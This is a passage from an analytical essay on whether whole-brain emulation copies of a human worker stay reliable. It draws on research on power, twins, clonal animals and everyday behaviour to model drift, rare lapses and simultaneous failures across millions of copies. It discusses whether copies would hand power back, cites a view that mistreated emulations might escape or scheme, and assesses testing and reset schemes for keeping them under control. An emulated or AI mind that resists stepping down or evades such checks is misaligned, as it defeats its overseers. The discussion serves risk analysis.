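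Defenders of the field have better evidence in *Are many sex/gender differences really power differences?* (2024), which examined 270 statistically significant results from experiments on power. If such results were mostly flukes, many would only just pass the threshold for significance, whereas real effects produce a large number that pass it easily. The 270 results fit the pattern expected of real effects, and the estimated chance that a typical study would detect its effect was 84%. If that were true of every study, about five in six exact repeats should succeed. The repeats listed above did much worse, but there are only a few, and researchers tend to repeat findings they doubt.

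Power probably does affect people, but the figure of 84% is an average over many kinds of experiment and doesn't show that any one of them is reliable. The best-supported claim is that people with real control over others' money take more of it. The claim that power makes personality matter more rests mainly on small samples and imagined power, although it agrees with the better evidence that traits matter more in loosely structured jobs.

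People can also feel more powerful without behaving differently. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes a 2015 attempt to replicate a famous study in which people adopted expansive poses. Participants felt more powerful, but they took no more risks and their hormones didn't change. *On power and its corrupting effects* (2023), a review arguing that power corrupts, still repeats the original study's claim that the poses change hormones.

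### People who rise and people who are appointed

Studies of real promotions don't avoid the problem with Dearnaley's autocrats, because firms promote people who want to rise and whom their superiors like. Bosses would promote Mischel's man who is friendly to his superiors and harsh to his juniors. His new staff would find him a bully, and anyone comparing his reputation before and after would blame the promotion for the way he already treated juniors.

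The survey by DeCelles and colleagues can't rule this out. If selfish employees with a weak moral identity report feeling powerful, power may have made them selfish, or their selfishness may have helped them gain it. The long-running surveys of life events don't settle the question either, because promotion isn't among the ten events they cover, and a new job can bring more power, less or the same. Researchers would need to measure people's traits before a promotion and again some years later, and do the same for equally ambitious and well-liked colleagues who weren't promoted.

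An employer of copies would give someone power because she never sought it, which firms seldom do. In that respect, the Swiss leaders, whom the researchers picked at random, are closer to a promoted copy than most human managers are. But their leadership lasted only 15 rounds of a game, and a copy's could last decades.

### Docility with nobody above

It is harder to predict how a docile person will use power than how a diligent or kind person will, because docility is a disposition toward people above her. Once nobody directs her, she has no orders to accept or resist, so we can't infer what she'll do next from twenty years of obedience. This follows from the meaning of the word. She could rule cruelly or well, and either would be consistent with her docility.

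A copy can reach this position without anyone making it a ruler. If its owner sends one instruction a day, a copy that runs at 1,000 times human speed and makes 50 decisions in each day it experiences will make 50,000 decisions per instruction. Unless the instruction is general enough to cover those decisions, the copy's docility will affect almost none of its work.

What the copy does instead depends on why the template was docile. The table lists some possibilities, which are guesses about motives, not findings.

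| Why she obeyed | What remains when nobody is above her | What she might do |
|---|---|---|
| She likes to please people | The people below her | Run a kind department that tells the owner only good news |
| She feared punishment | No one to fear, except rivals | Relax, or guard her position anxiously |
| She dislikes making decisions | Decisions that nobody else will make | Hand them to whoever seems confident |
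| She thought the rules were right | The rules | Carry on much as before |
| Obedience got her what she wanted | What she wanted | Take it |

All five could have had identical records under a manager. The last would be Issawiki's case of friendliness as a means to an end, which would never have shown in an office that always rewarded obedience. Perhaps an employer should worry most about the third, because it leaves power with someone the employer never chose, though it worries Dearnaley's critics least.

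Docility has one clear use in a copy with power, when the owner returns and tells it to stop, change course or step down. A copy that is still docile will, by definition, comply. Whether it would still be docile after years without direction is an empirical question, and the evidence is thin and mostly discouraging. In experiments by Galinsky and colleagues, students who recalled having power yielded less to their peers. Lammers and colleagues list disobedience among the effects of recalling power, at least when the memory comes easily. Both results depend on the unreliable recall method. The Swiss experiments gave leaders real power but only ever increased it, so no leader had to give any up.

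In another of the 2008 experiments, Galinsky and colleagues told 49 students to record a speech for a policy they disliked, such as abolishing the free week before exams. The students had no choice, but those who had just recalled having power believed more strongly than the others that they had one. Afterwards they also agreed more with the speech (4.90 against 3.00 on an 11-point scale). If real power has the same effect, a copy in charge may lose its docility even while following instructions, because it could come to regard a policy as its own and resist when the owner reverses it.

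An employer who wants to know whether a candidate will hand power back should therefore look for someone who has done it, such as a club treasurer who stepped down when the members asked or a caretaker manager who returned to her old job without a fuss. That is better evidence than decades of obedience, though such people gave up far less power than a copy running a department of thousands would have to.

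## How far identical minds drift apart

Suppose the employer finds someone who once gave up power when asked, such as the club treasurer who stepped down, and starts a thousand copies of her. On the first morning, the copies would all be equally willing to step down. After ten years of separate working lives, some may be more willing than others, so the employer needs to know how different they will become.

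The nearest human evidence comes from identical twins.

### What identical twins have in common

Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that differ between people. Psychologists give many pairs of each kind the same personality test and correlate one twin's score with the other's. A correlation of 0 would mean twins are no more alike than strangers.

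The simplest version of the method splits the differences between people into three parts that add up to 1. G is the part due to genes, C is the part due to surroundings that make twins alike, such as their parents' income, and E is everything that makes twins differ. Then

identical twins' correlation = G + C

fraternal twins' correlation = G/2 + C

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves half of G, so G is twice the difference between the correlations. E is 1 minus the identical twins' correlation. If identical twins correlated .48 and fraternal twins .24, G would be .48, C zero and E .52. Psychologists call G the heritability. It describes a population, so a heritability of .48 doesn't mean that 48% of one woman's diligence comes from her genes.

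Vukasović and Bratko (2015), in *Heritability of personality*, pooled 62 sets of results from more than 100,000 people who had described their own personalities. The average heritability was .40. Twin studies gave .47, but studies of families and adopted children gave only .22. Identical twins share whole combinations of genes, which are broken up when a parent passes genes to a child, so twins may be alike in ways that parents and children are not. Twin studies may also overestimate heritability. According to *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences*, they assume that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins'. If parents treat identical twins more alike, some of the effect of that treatment is counted as genetic.

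Twins who grew up in different homes avoid most of that problem. In a later paper also called *Heritability of Personality*, Bratko, Butković and Vukasović Hlupić (2017) reported correlations of .54 for identical twins raised together and .45 for those raised apart, so growing up in the same home seems to add little. If the correlation between two people with the same genes is about .5, the odds formula implies that when one is above the median on a trait, the other has about a 67% chance of being above it too.

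### What makes identical twins differ

The remaining half is E, which researchers call the "non-shared environment". E is whatever is left after the method subtracts everything twins share. That includes different friends, teachers and illnesses, as the name suggests, but also measurement error, mutations that arise in one twin's body, chance changes in the chemical marks that control how active genes are, and other random events.

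As with the long-term studies, we can correct the correlations between identical twins for measurement error by dividing them by the test's reliability. With the reliability of .8 used earlier, .45 becomes .56 and .54 becomes .68. So about two-fifths of the apparent difference between the twins is probably error in the questionnaires, and their true correlation is somewhere around .6.

Bratko and colleagues point out that when researchers measure specific experiences that one twin or sibling had and the other didn't, they find much smaller effects than the size of E, the variation attributed to nonshared environment, would suggest. Perhaps thousands of small experiences add up, or perhaps much of the difference comes from chance in how the two brains grew.

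An employer would prefer the second answer. Chance affected how the template's brain grew, but that was before the scan, so every copy starts with the same effects. Only events after the scan can make the copies differ.

Age matters too. Briley and Tucker-Drob (2014), in *Genetic and Environmental Continuity in Personality Development*, pooled long-term studies to find out why personality becomes much more stable between childhood and adulthood. By middle adulthood, genes and environment contribute about equally to that stability. Tucker-Drob and Briley (2015) found that heritability changes with age in very similar ways for all of the Big Five, so diligence probably follows the same trend.

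The environment could keep a person's traits stable through lasting marks that past experience left on the brain, or through the continuing influence of their job, marriage and friends. A scan would capture only the marks on the brain. The studies don't distinguish between the two, so an employer who copies a 50-year-old gets all of the genetic half of her stability and an unknown share of the environmental half.

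### Identical animals in identical surroundings

Researchers can raise animals in fairly similar conditions, which they can't do with human twins. Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reprints, with notes, a 2013 paper by Julia Freund and colleagues, who put 40 inbred female mice, genetically almost identical, into one large enclosure for three months. Each mouse carried a tiny transponder that let 20 antennas record where it went. The researchers scored how evenly each mouse spread its time over the enclosure and added up its scores from four 24-day periods.

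The variance in these totals (the square of the standard deviation) was 22 times as large at the end as after the first period. Most of that increase would have happened even if the mice had differed by the same amounts in every period, because the gaps between their totals would have grown fourfold and the variance sixteenfold. A 22-fold rise in variance means the gaps grew 4.7-fold, so the differences within each period were on average at least 17% larger than in the first. The real growth was probably greater, because 17% would be right only if every mouse had kept its rank, and a mouse's early roaming did not reliably predict how it changed later.

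*Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* describes a similar experiment that averaged its data over three-week blocks. The differences among its 38 mice also grew. Fifteen mice kept exploring widely, and another fifteen explored less and less.

The mice's brains also differed. In the 2013 experiment, mice that roamed more evenly had grown more new neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory (a correlation of .46). How much they ran about mattered little. One explanation, set out in *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, is that behaviour changes the brain and the changed brain then alters behaviour, so a mouse that happens to explore slightly more at the start goes on to explore even more.

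But the mice lived together, so some may have differed because others had taken the best nests. *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions* (Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf, 2017) studied the Amazon molly, an all-female fish whose young are clones of their mother. To remove the influence of other fish, the researchers raised some alone from birth. Others spent their first 7 or 28 days in groups of four. When the fish were seven weeks old, the researchers put each one in an empty round tank four times and measured how far it swam.

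Repeatability, the share of all the variation in behaviour that comes from lasting differences between individuals, was .35 both for the fish kept alone and for those with a week of company, and .29 for those with four weeks. It is also the correlation to expect between two single observations of the same animals, so .35 is just above Mischel's range for people. The clones varied about as much as ordinary fish of a related species that the same laboratory had tested.

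Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, then looked for when the differences begin. They moved 26 newborn mollies into separate, identical tanks and photographed them every three seconds, 11 hours a day, for ten weeks. On the first day, the repeatability of swimming speed from hour to hour was already .65. A fish's speed in its first week predicted its speed in its tenth, and the differences between fish gradually widened over that time.

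A larger experiment, *Born This Way* (Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues, 2026), found weaker differences at the start. Among 107 mollies filmed for four weeks, the repeatability of speed stayed under .2 until after the third week. Mothers accounted for 66% of the variation in speed, even though they were clones too, and lasting differences between a mother's own young accounted for only 6%. The pattern was reversed for time spent near a shelter, with 2% due to mothers and 27% to individuals. The 2022 experiment found no effect of the mother, but it compared only eight mothers, against 13 in the new one. So fish with identical genes and tanks still differ, but a good deal of the difference may already exist at birth.

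### Why copies are not twins

Twins and clones share genes, but each builds its own brain. Copies start with the same adult brain, including every memory and habit up to the moment of the scan. Newborn mollies differ in speed because of something that happened before or around birth, and two copies can't differ for that kind of reason. The correlation between the personalities of two fresh copies is 1, while twins already differ when they first take a personality test.

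The animals were also very young and their behaviour was still forming, while an employer would probably copy an adult. Differences between adult twins may not keep widening. In *Person-Environment Fit Underlying Personality Development in Middle and Late Adulthood*, Beam and Sharp (2024) studied Swedish twins aged 36 to 91. People's choice of surroundings seemed to preserve existing differences within families, with less sign that it intensified them. The study examined neuroticism, extraversion and openness, so the result may not extend to conscientiousness.

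If an emulation contains no random element, two copies that receive exactly the same inputs will behave identically for as long as they run, which no laboratory can achieve with mice. But an employer wouldn't want a thousand copies to answer the same message. Each would get different work, so their experiences would diverge from the first message.

Other differences between copies and twins are worse for the employer. Copies could run for centuries of subjective time, far longer than any twin study, and under conditions that no twins have experienced. Copies also can't choose their surroundings, so they could not preserve their traits in the way the Swedish twins seem to have done.

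### Two copies after ten years

The models of a lasting share and a steady fade, which described how a person's traits change over time, also give an estimate of how far copies drift apart. No published study makes this calculation, and its inputs are illustrative.

As before, s is the permanent share and a is the fraction of the fading part that survives each year, so after t years each copy has kept a^t of the fading part. Its own experiences have replaced the remainder, and if the two copies live separately, those replacements have nothing in common. To find the correlation between the copies, we multiply the fractions of the fading part that each has kept, which gives a^t × a^t, or a^(2t), and add the permanent share:

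likeness of two copies = s + (1 − s) × a^(2t).

With s = .6 and a = .9, the likeness after ten years is .6 + .4 × .9^20, or .65. If everything fades and a = .97, it is .97^20, or .54. These correlations across many templates measure how well one copy's standing would predict the other's if an employer made two copies of each of many different people.

| Years since copying | Copy and template at the scan, lasting share of .6 | Copy and template at the scan, everything fades | Two copies, lasting share of .6 | Two copies, everything fades |
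|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .96 | .97 | .92 | .94 |
| 5 | .84 | .86 | .74 | .74 |
| 10 | .74 | .74 | .65 | .54 |
| 25 | .63 | .47 | .60 | .22 |
| 100 | .60 | .05 | .60 | .00 |

Two copies grow apart faster than either grows away from the template, because both are changing. The earlier formula for a single person applies, with the time doubled, so two copies that have lived apart for ten years are as similar to each other as a person is to herself twenty years earlier.

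On these figures, copies that start out identical would be about as alike after ten years as adult identical twins are, once we allow for error in the twins' test scores (.56 to .68).

But that is probably too pessimistic. In the survey of American adults, conscientiousness correlated .77 over twenty years and agreeableness .75, so the doubling rule implies that copies would correlate about .75 after ten years. The rule also assumes that all change comes from separate experience. If some comes from within the person, such as how she ages or reacts to a new kind of work, her copies will change in similar ways and stay more alike. On the other hand, the Americans' steady surroundings probably helped them keep their traits.

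The likeness also determines how much a workforce of copies varies. If strangers vary on a trait with a standard deviation of 1, copies of one person vary with a standard deviation of √(1 − likeness). After ten years, that is .59 with the lasting share and .68 if everything fades. If a firm replaced a thousand employees with a thousand copies of one person to get a uniform staff, after a decade the copies would vary about 60% to 70% as much as the original employees did.

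### Loyalty to the original

Copying is attractive partly because an owner could test one mind thoroughly and then trust all its copies. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines owners who put copies from one saved state through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations until they are sure of its loyalties. They could then staff an army, a bureaucracy or a police force with copies that all want the same things. But he worries that the copies would "change their values in response to differing experiences", so the owners' knowledge of the copies' motives would go out of date. He proposes that copies consent to deletion after a limited time.

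The AI researcher Cole Wyeth is more hopeful about how an emulation would start out and just as worried about the long run. Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, argues that emulation proves that a more capable mind can be loyal to a less capable one. He expects that if he were the emulation, he would not scheme against his original, even if he ran much faster. He thinks a typical emulation would care "at least a little bit" about its original, and some people's emulations could be almost perfectly loyal. But without deliberate countermeasures, he thinks, an emulation would drift away from the original's state of mind and would have to keep studying her to keep understanding what she wants. He suspects that near-perfect loyalty would usually decay into weak loyalty, or in some cases something worse.

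His view resembles the model with a lasting share, in which likeness falls quickly at first and then levels off. If two versions of a person have lived for different lengths of time, the sum of those times replaces 2t in the formula. After one calendar year, a copy that runs at 100 times human speed has lived 100 years and its original has lived one. Their likeness is then .60 if 60% of the differences are permanent, and .05 if everything fades. The original might find the copy as familiar as a relative, or might find a stranger with her childhood memories. These figures are for traits, though, and nobody has measured whether loyalty lasts longer than conscientiousness or fades sooner.

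Wyeth's argument is more useful to someone who copies herself than to an employer. The emulation he describes is fond of its original because it remembers being her, and it has no such reason to be fond of a company that bought the scan. He also names conditions that would break the bond. An emulation could probably be tortured into acting against its original, and one whose original forced it to work constantly for no reward might try to escape and steal the original's life. The employers Caplan describes, who threaten copies with horrible pain, would create such conditions.

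### Scatter and common shift

Copies may drift apart, with some becoming more careful and others less, or they may all change in the same direction because the same new conditions act on the same mind. A formula for likeness can't detect this second kind of change, called a common shift, because two copies that have both become careless are still alike.

An employer would soon notice if copies of the same mind came to behave differently from each other. Suppose a thousand copies of Ruth approve payments, and after some years a few skip 2 checks in 1,000 while others skip 40. Any manager who ranks the copies will find the bad ones. If every copy skips 10 in 1,000, no copy stands out, and the manager may decide that 10 is the normal error rate for the job.

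Gallagher and colleagues kept half of their 107 young mollies in water that flowed from a tank with a predatory fish in it. They fed the predator a small molly twice a week so that the water would carry the molly's chemical alarm signals. The exposed fish swam more slowly and stayed closer to shelter than the unexposed fish, but they differed from one another just as much. Comparing the exposed fish only with each other would therefore have missed this common shift, which the researchers detected because they had kept other fish in clean water.

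Competition could also shift many copies in the same way. Shulman expects owners to experiment with altering the emulation software, and he fears they would adopt changes that raise productivity even at some risk to the copies' sanity or values. Such a change would affect every copy running the new version.

Copies may also shift together within one office and not in another. Freund and colleagues expected each new group of mice to form a slightly different society, so that the differences between mice would vary between repeats of the experiment. Two offices staffed from the same saved state might likewise settle into different habits, with everybody doing the second check in one and nobody doing it in the other. An employer could catch this by comparing offices, if at least one had stayed careful.

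The earlier forecast gave a template two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness about a 1 in 70 chance of being below average ten years later. How that risk is spread across copies depends on why they change. If the change comes from separate experience, the employer should expect roughly 14 below-average copies in every 1,000, and can find and replace them. If it comes from the way this mind reacts to the work, there is about a 1 in 70 chance that nearly all 1,000 will be below average.

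The employer can't learn from the long-running surveys whether copies would change in the same way or drift apart, because each participant lived only once. If one woman becomes more careful in a new job and another becomes less careful, the cause may be differences between the women or chance events in their first year. Studying identical twins who both went through the same upheaval, such as conscription or emigration, could help to separate these causes. If twins tended to change in the same direction, copies would probably have an even stronger tendency to do so, since they share much more than their genes.

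## Rare lapses in a mind copied millions of times

A copy can keep its template's traits and still lapse occasionally. In her old office, Ruth skipped one check in 1,000, and her character was the same on the days she skipped one. An employer with one Ruth can tolerate that. If it runs a million copies of her, some are lapsing at any given moment, and the worst lapses may cost more than the good work earns.

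### One person's range of states

In *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), the psychologist William Fleeson asks how much a person's behavior varies from one occasion to another. He had measured this in 2001 with experience sampling, the method Diener and Larsen used when they gave students alarm watches. In a typical study, participants carry a handheld computer for a few weeks and several times a day rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how extraverted, agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable and intellectual they are at that moment. The ratings show how often each person acts at each level of each trait.

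On every trait, one person's ratings varied more from moment to moment than averages varied between people. They varied as much as ratings of happiness and distress, which most people think of as passing moods. A figure in W. W. Norton's *Traits and Types*, based on Fleeson's data, shows that a typical person's states over two weeks covered almost the whole scale on every trait. Conscientiousness fluctuated more than agreeableness.

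Fleeson then averaged each person's ratings week by week, and these averages hardly changed. The averages for one week typically correlated about .9 with those for another, which he counts among the highest correlations in psychology.

Fleeson and Gallagher (2009), in *The Implications of Big-Five Standing for the Distribution of Trait Manifestation*, combined fifteen experience-sampling studies. People again varied more from moment to moment than they differed from one another. They wrote that "the typical individual routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states" (quoted in *How Stable, Really?*). Scores on an ordinary personality questionnaire still predicted how people acted on average and, less well, how they acted at a random moment.

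The same numbers explain why people act inconsistently from moment to moment but have stable weekly averages. *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality* reports on more than 900 people over six days. Differences between people accounted for only 16% of the variance in how extraverted they acted, and 26% for agreeableness and neuroticism. The rest was variation within each person. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites a similar range, 18% to 33%. This share is also the expected correlation between two reports picked at random from each person, so on single moments these adults look about as inconsistent as Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren. But averaging cancels most of the momentary variation. If single reports correlate .2 and each person makes 35 a week (an illustrative figure), the Spearman-Brown formula gives a correlation of .90 between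 one week's average and the next, which is what Fleeson found.

Using the same illustrative share of 20%, we can compare a worker who is more conscientious on average than 84% of people with one who is more conscientious than only 16%. If we pick a random moment from each of their lives, the second worker will be acting more conscientiously than the first about one time in four.

Fleeson concluded that both sides of the person-situation debate were right. Situationists are right that traits predict a single act poorly, and trait theorists are right that a person's average behavior over a few weeks is very stable. He says each side has conceded the other's point, so "there is no need for continued animosity". This seems correct as a description of ordinary life, and an employer who needs a million payments checked tolerably well can rely on the stable average. But a lapse is a single act,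 and the worst lapses are so rare that Fleeson's studies have almost no data on them.

Lapses depend on how much behaviour varies as well as on its average. Fleeson found that people differ reliably in how much they vary. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, weekly averages correlated about .93 to .96 from one week to the next, while the spread of a person's states correlated about .67 to .82. So steadiness is something like a trait, but it takes longer to measure. Shryock, Condon and Weston studied emotions in *The stability of intraindividual means and standard deviations of affect* and found that a person's average needed about 14 reports to reach a one-year stability of .50, while the spread needed about 42.

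### Good and bad days at work

Work seems to steady people only a little. *The curvilinear relationship between work pressure and momentary task performance*, a small study using 327 reports from 55 workers, found that 55% of the variance in performance was within the same worker and 45% was between workers. The 55% is not a fixed figure for all work, because the within-person share differs substantially from study to study. *What Predicts Within-Person Variance in Applied Psychology Constructs?* (2019) notes this variation and examines how much of it comes from what researchers measure and how they measure it.

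A worker's rule-breaking also varies from day to day. *Do Affective Dynamic Features Predict Job Performance?*, a thesis, analysed daily diaries that 597 workers kept for an average of 51 days each. The way a worker's mood changed, including how much it swung, predicted how much their performance and "counterproductive work behaviour" (acts that harm an employer, from idling to theft) varied, even after controlling for average mood. An employer choosing between two equally cheerful and diligent candidates therefore has some reason to prefer the one with steadier moods.

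Honesty may be steadier than most traits. In *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being*, 199 people rated themselves daily, and their honesty and kindness varied less than their leadership and teamwork. This is mildly reassuring, though people may be reluctant to record their own dishonesty.

Boredom is an obvious possible cause of lapses in a copy that does nothing but approve payments. But most studies of boredom and misbehaviour at work have compared different workers at a single time, as Kim, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Within-Person Dynamics of Job Boredom and Counterproductive Work Behavior*, so it is unclear whether boredom leads people to misbehave or misbehaviour leaves them bored.

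### Three lapses a day

To see what scale does, suppose that a copy commits a serious lapse, such as approving a payment it knows to be fraudulent, whenever its state falls 5 standard deviations below its own average. The standard deviation here is the copy's own spread from moment to moment. All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Under a normal curve, the chance of a state that low is about 2.9 in 10 million. If one person made ten such decisions a day, we would expect one lapse in about 950 years, and any reference would call that person completely reliable. A million copies making ten decisions a day make 10 million decisions, so the employer should expect

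1,000,000 × 10 × 0.00000029 ≈ 3 lapses a day.

The count is very sensitive to small changes in the copies.

| What changes | Expected lapses a day |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| Average falls by half a standard deviation | 34 |
| Average falls by a whole standard deviation | 317 |
| Average stays put, spread widens by 10% | 27 |

The normal curve falls so steeply five standard deviations from the mean that a small shift toward the threshold multiplies the number of lapses. If the mean falls by half a standard deviation, lapses become about twelve times as common, because the threshold is then only 4.5 standard deviations away.

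But a fall of half a person's own standard deviation is large. If a fifth of the variance is between people, as before, the spread within one person is twice the spread between people's averages, so the fall would take a copy from the middle of the population to about the 16th percentile. The life events in the long-running surveys typically moved people by about a twentieth as much, and a change of that size in the wrong direction would raise the count by only about 14%. The twelvefold increase is a risk if emulated work changes people far more than a new job or a divorce does.

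A candidate whose diligence has a 10% wider spread than another's would lapse nine or ten times as often. That difference in spread is easy to miss when comparing the two. If what Shryock and his colleagues found for emotions holds for diligence, estimating a spread reliably takes about three times as many observations as estimating an average.

### Why the normal curve fails so far out

Nobody has checked whether human behaviour follows a normal curve 5 standard deviations from the average, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. If lapses were as rare as the calculation assumes, there would be less than a 1% chance of finding even one among the 30,565 daily reports from 597 people in the thesis on moods.

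Rating scales also limit how extreme a recorded lapse can be. A person who averages 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1, can't score more than 4 standard deviations below that average, because the scale stops at 1. Someone who ignores an email all afternoon and someone who empties the company's account might both circle 1 for conscientiousness.

Participants also report on ordinary days. People are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire during a breakdown or a theft, so the data probably leave out the days most useful for studying lapses.

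Extreme acts often come from special triggers rather than an unusually bad mood. The men who went to 450 volts in Milgram's laboratory had met a situation that most people never meet. Suppose that one payment in a million arrives with such a trigger, for example a forged but frightening order from the top of the firm, and that Ruth gives in half the time. The copies would meet ten triggers a day and lapse five times, which is more than all the lapses from ordinary variation. Ruth herself, making ten decisions a day for 250 days a year, would make 100,000 in forty years. She would have about a 90% chance of never meeting a trigger, so her spotless record would be little evidence of how she would respond to one.

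Statisticians describe such possibilities with curves that have heavier tails, where extreme values are less rare than in a normal curve. Student's t is a family of these curves, and the fewer its "degrees of freedom", the heavier the tails. In the table, each curve is rescaled to the same average and standard deviation, and the lapse is still 5 standard deviations below average.

| Shape of one copy's distribution | Chance of a state at least 2 standard deviations below average | Expected lapses a day among a million copies |
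|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.3% | 3 |
| Student's t, 30 degrees of freedom | 2.4% | 71 |
| Student's t, 10 degrees of freedom | 2.5% | 1,150 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 2.5% | 6,600 |

The four curves look almost the same in the middle column, which is roughly what an employer could observe in a few months of ordinary work, but their values in the last column differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

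The normal curve could also overestimate such lapses. There may be a limit to how badly some people will behave, so that Ruth on her worst day skips checks and snaps at colleagues but never approves a payment she knows is fraudulent. The true count would then be zero. The figure of three a day shows only that a lapse too rare to appear in one person's life can happen daily among a million copies, but we can't determine from ordinary records whether it will.

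### Copies that lapse together

The figure of three lapses a day is based on the assumption that the copies fail independently, as strangers would. In that case, the number would vary from day to day but seldom by much, and the employer would see ten or more in one day about once every three or four years.

Copies of one mind can lapse together. If the software has no random element, a message that causes a lapse in one copy also causes one in any other copy that receives it in the same state. The table keeps the original assumptions, including an average of 3 lapses a day, and varies only how many copies share the same state and inputs.

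| Copies in step with one another | How often a lapse happens | Copies that lapse at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 3 times a day | 1 |
| Groups of 1,000 | About once a year | 1,000 |
| All 1,000,000 | About once in 950 years | 1,000,000 |

The long-run average is the same in every row. Yet in the last row, the employer would almost certainly see no lapses for decades and would take this as proof that the template was excellent, until one day every copy approved a fraudulent payment. But if the copies ran at 1,000 times human speed and made ten decisions in each of their own days, 950 of their years would pass in less than one calendar year.

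A firm would give its copies different work, but some inputs go to all of them, such as a policy change, a software update, or a rumour that the firm is about to delete the whole department. If the copies share an if-then pattern, one trigger can set them off even when they are in quite different moods. An outsider might look for such a trigger, and someone who found wording that persuaded one copy to release a payment could send it to all of them in the same minute.

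Drift gives some protection against copies lapsing together. Copies that have lived apart for years have different moods, memories and habits, so a message that reaches one at a weak moment will reach most of the others at a better one. But drift also makes the copies less like the template their employer chose. Fresh copies are the most predictable while things go well, but they are also the most likely to go wrong together. Drift protects less against a trigger that works through a lasting feature of the template, because the copies keep that feature.

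### Jobs where one lapse is enough

How much any of this matters depends on the job. If the copies answer customers' letters, a lapse is a rude letter, and three rude letters among 10 million are nothing. If the copies hold the keys to something they all share, such as the firm's main account, a power grid or a laboratory's stock of dangerous viruses, one lapse may be enough to ruin everyone. What counts then is the chance of at least one lapse, which for N independent decisions, each with a chance p of going wrong, is

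1 − (1 − p)^N.

With the original figures, the chance that at least one copy lapses on any given day is about 94%. An employer could cut the chance of a lapse to about 10% a year by giving the keys to only 100 copies, which together would make 1,000 decisions a day. Limiting access can't make a mind safe if it lapses often, though. With the heaviest tail in the table, at least one of those 100 copies would lapse on nearly half of all days.

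One reply is that human organisations already use checks to cope with rare lapses. A country with 100 million workers has far more lapses than a firm with a million copies of one mind, and its banks still function. A second person signs large payments, auditors look for missing money, and courts and insurers deal with much of the harm from lapses that the checks miss.

The reply is strong, and the arithmetic supports it as long as the copies lapse independently. If a second copy has to approve every payment, a fraud gets through only when both copies lapse at once, which has a probability of p × p. With the normal curve, this would happen about once in 3,300 years. Even with the heaviest tail, the number of frauds would drop from 6,600 a day to about 4. Choosing a better template is unlikely to reduce fraud as much.

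But a firm that hires people gets independence with little effort, because the clerk and the countersigner are different people. When both are copies of Ruth and read the same forged order, whatever persuaded the first may well persuade the second. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If only one lapse in ten has a cause that affects both copies, about 660 fraudulent payments a day get through with the heaviest tail, instead of 4. Docility makes the problem worse if the shared cause is an instruction, because a mind chosen for accepting direction will accept it at both desks.

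Checks that work afterwards, such as audits and refunds, don't need the second copy to be alert at the same moment, but they help only where the firm can undo the harm. The firm can sometimes recover a payment, but it can't recall a released virus. Speed also leaves less time to undo harm, because a copy running at 1,000 times human speed can act on a mistake for about six weeks of its own time while a human auditor is away for an hour.

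For jobs where one lapse is enough to cause serious harm, the employer should want the second signature to come from a different mind, ideally one with a different temperament and a different reason for obeying. Finding and scanning a second template would be expensive, but the employer could then copy the checker cheaply, as often as it copies Ruth.

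## Whether testing and resetting copies can settle the question in advance

An employer looking for a second template must again judge from a person's ordinary life how their mind will behave as software. Shulman's proposal would replace most of that judgement with experiment. The employer would run the candidate's emulation in the new workplace, see what it does, and then keep every working copy close to the tested state. An employer who can put the person in a new setting as often as it likes may not need the theory a psychologist needs to predict how they will act there.

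### The procedure step by step

Shulman was writing about which groups of emulations would outcompete others, so he didn't set out his ideas as a protocol, but they can be arranged as four steps in order.

| Step | Problem it should solve |
|---|---|
| Save the emulation's state regularly and keep the best one | Good and bad days |
| Run copies of that state through psychological tests and staged situations | Hidden if-then patterns and rare lapses |
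| Observe the emulation software directly while the copies respond | Copies that behave well for the wrong reasons |
| Put copies to work, delete each after a short run, and start a fresh one | Drift |

Shulman proposes the first step to raise productivity. People work worse when they are tired, distracted or bored, so an employer could start a copy from its best hour, give it one short job and delete it before the hour ends. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold. It would also help an employer worried about lapses, because no copy would reach the end of a bad week. On the normal curve used earlier, starting every copy half a standard deviation above its usual average would cut serious lapses among a million copies from about three a day to one every five days, though nobody knows whether the curve holds that far out. But the best state for one purpose may be a poor one for another.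 Ruth, for example, could skip the most checks in the same hour that she approves the most payments.

The second step is the most powerful because it allows an experiment that psychologists can't do. They can't have a person meet the same boss for the first time twice. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon describes how someone could "carefully test and retest somebody", starting them up from the beginning each time. The employer could give one copy a fair boss, an identical copy an unfair one, and a third no way to quit. Any difference in their behaviour would come from how the employer treated them. The test would reveal in an afternoon that Dennis obeys only while he is free to leave.

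The employer could also test conditions together. Running 1,000 copies through every combination of ten job features takes about a million runs. No psychology department could come close to that, but a firm that plans to employ a million copies could manage it. With thirty features there are more than a billion combinations, and the employer would again have to assume that reactions to separate features roughly add up.

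The third step requires someone to read a mind's loyalties from its software, but an emulation could work without anybody knowing how. In the comments on Econlib, Tom West proposed removing self-awareness from emulations. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain whose removal would do this and leave the rest working. West agreed, but couldn't imagine people emulating a brain without first understanding its components far better than they do now. If he is right, the employer might be able to look for disloyalty directly. Otherwise it can judge the copies only by their behaviour.

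The fourth step, resetting, makes the second step, testing, more useful, and this seems to be the best idea in the scheme. Tests on fresh copies reveal little about copies that have worked for ten years, because those will have drifted. If the employer resets every copy after a week, no copy will work that long, and the employer can run week-long tests that match the work.

Resets don't remove a fault that was already in the template, though, and they erase what a copy has learned. A human clerk who falls for a forged order will probably be warier next time, but a copy that falls for one and is then reset will fall for it again. An outsider who finds a trick that works can keep using it until the employer notices.

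### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose the copies handle n staged payments without a serious lapse. If each payment has a chance p of causing one, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

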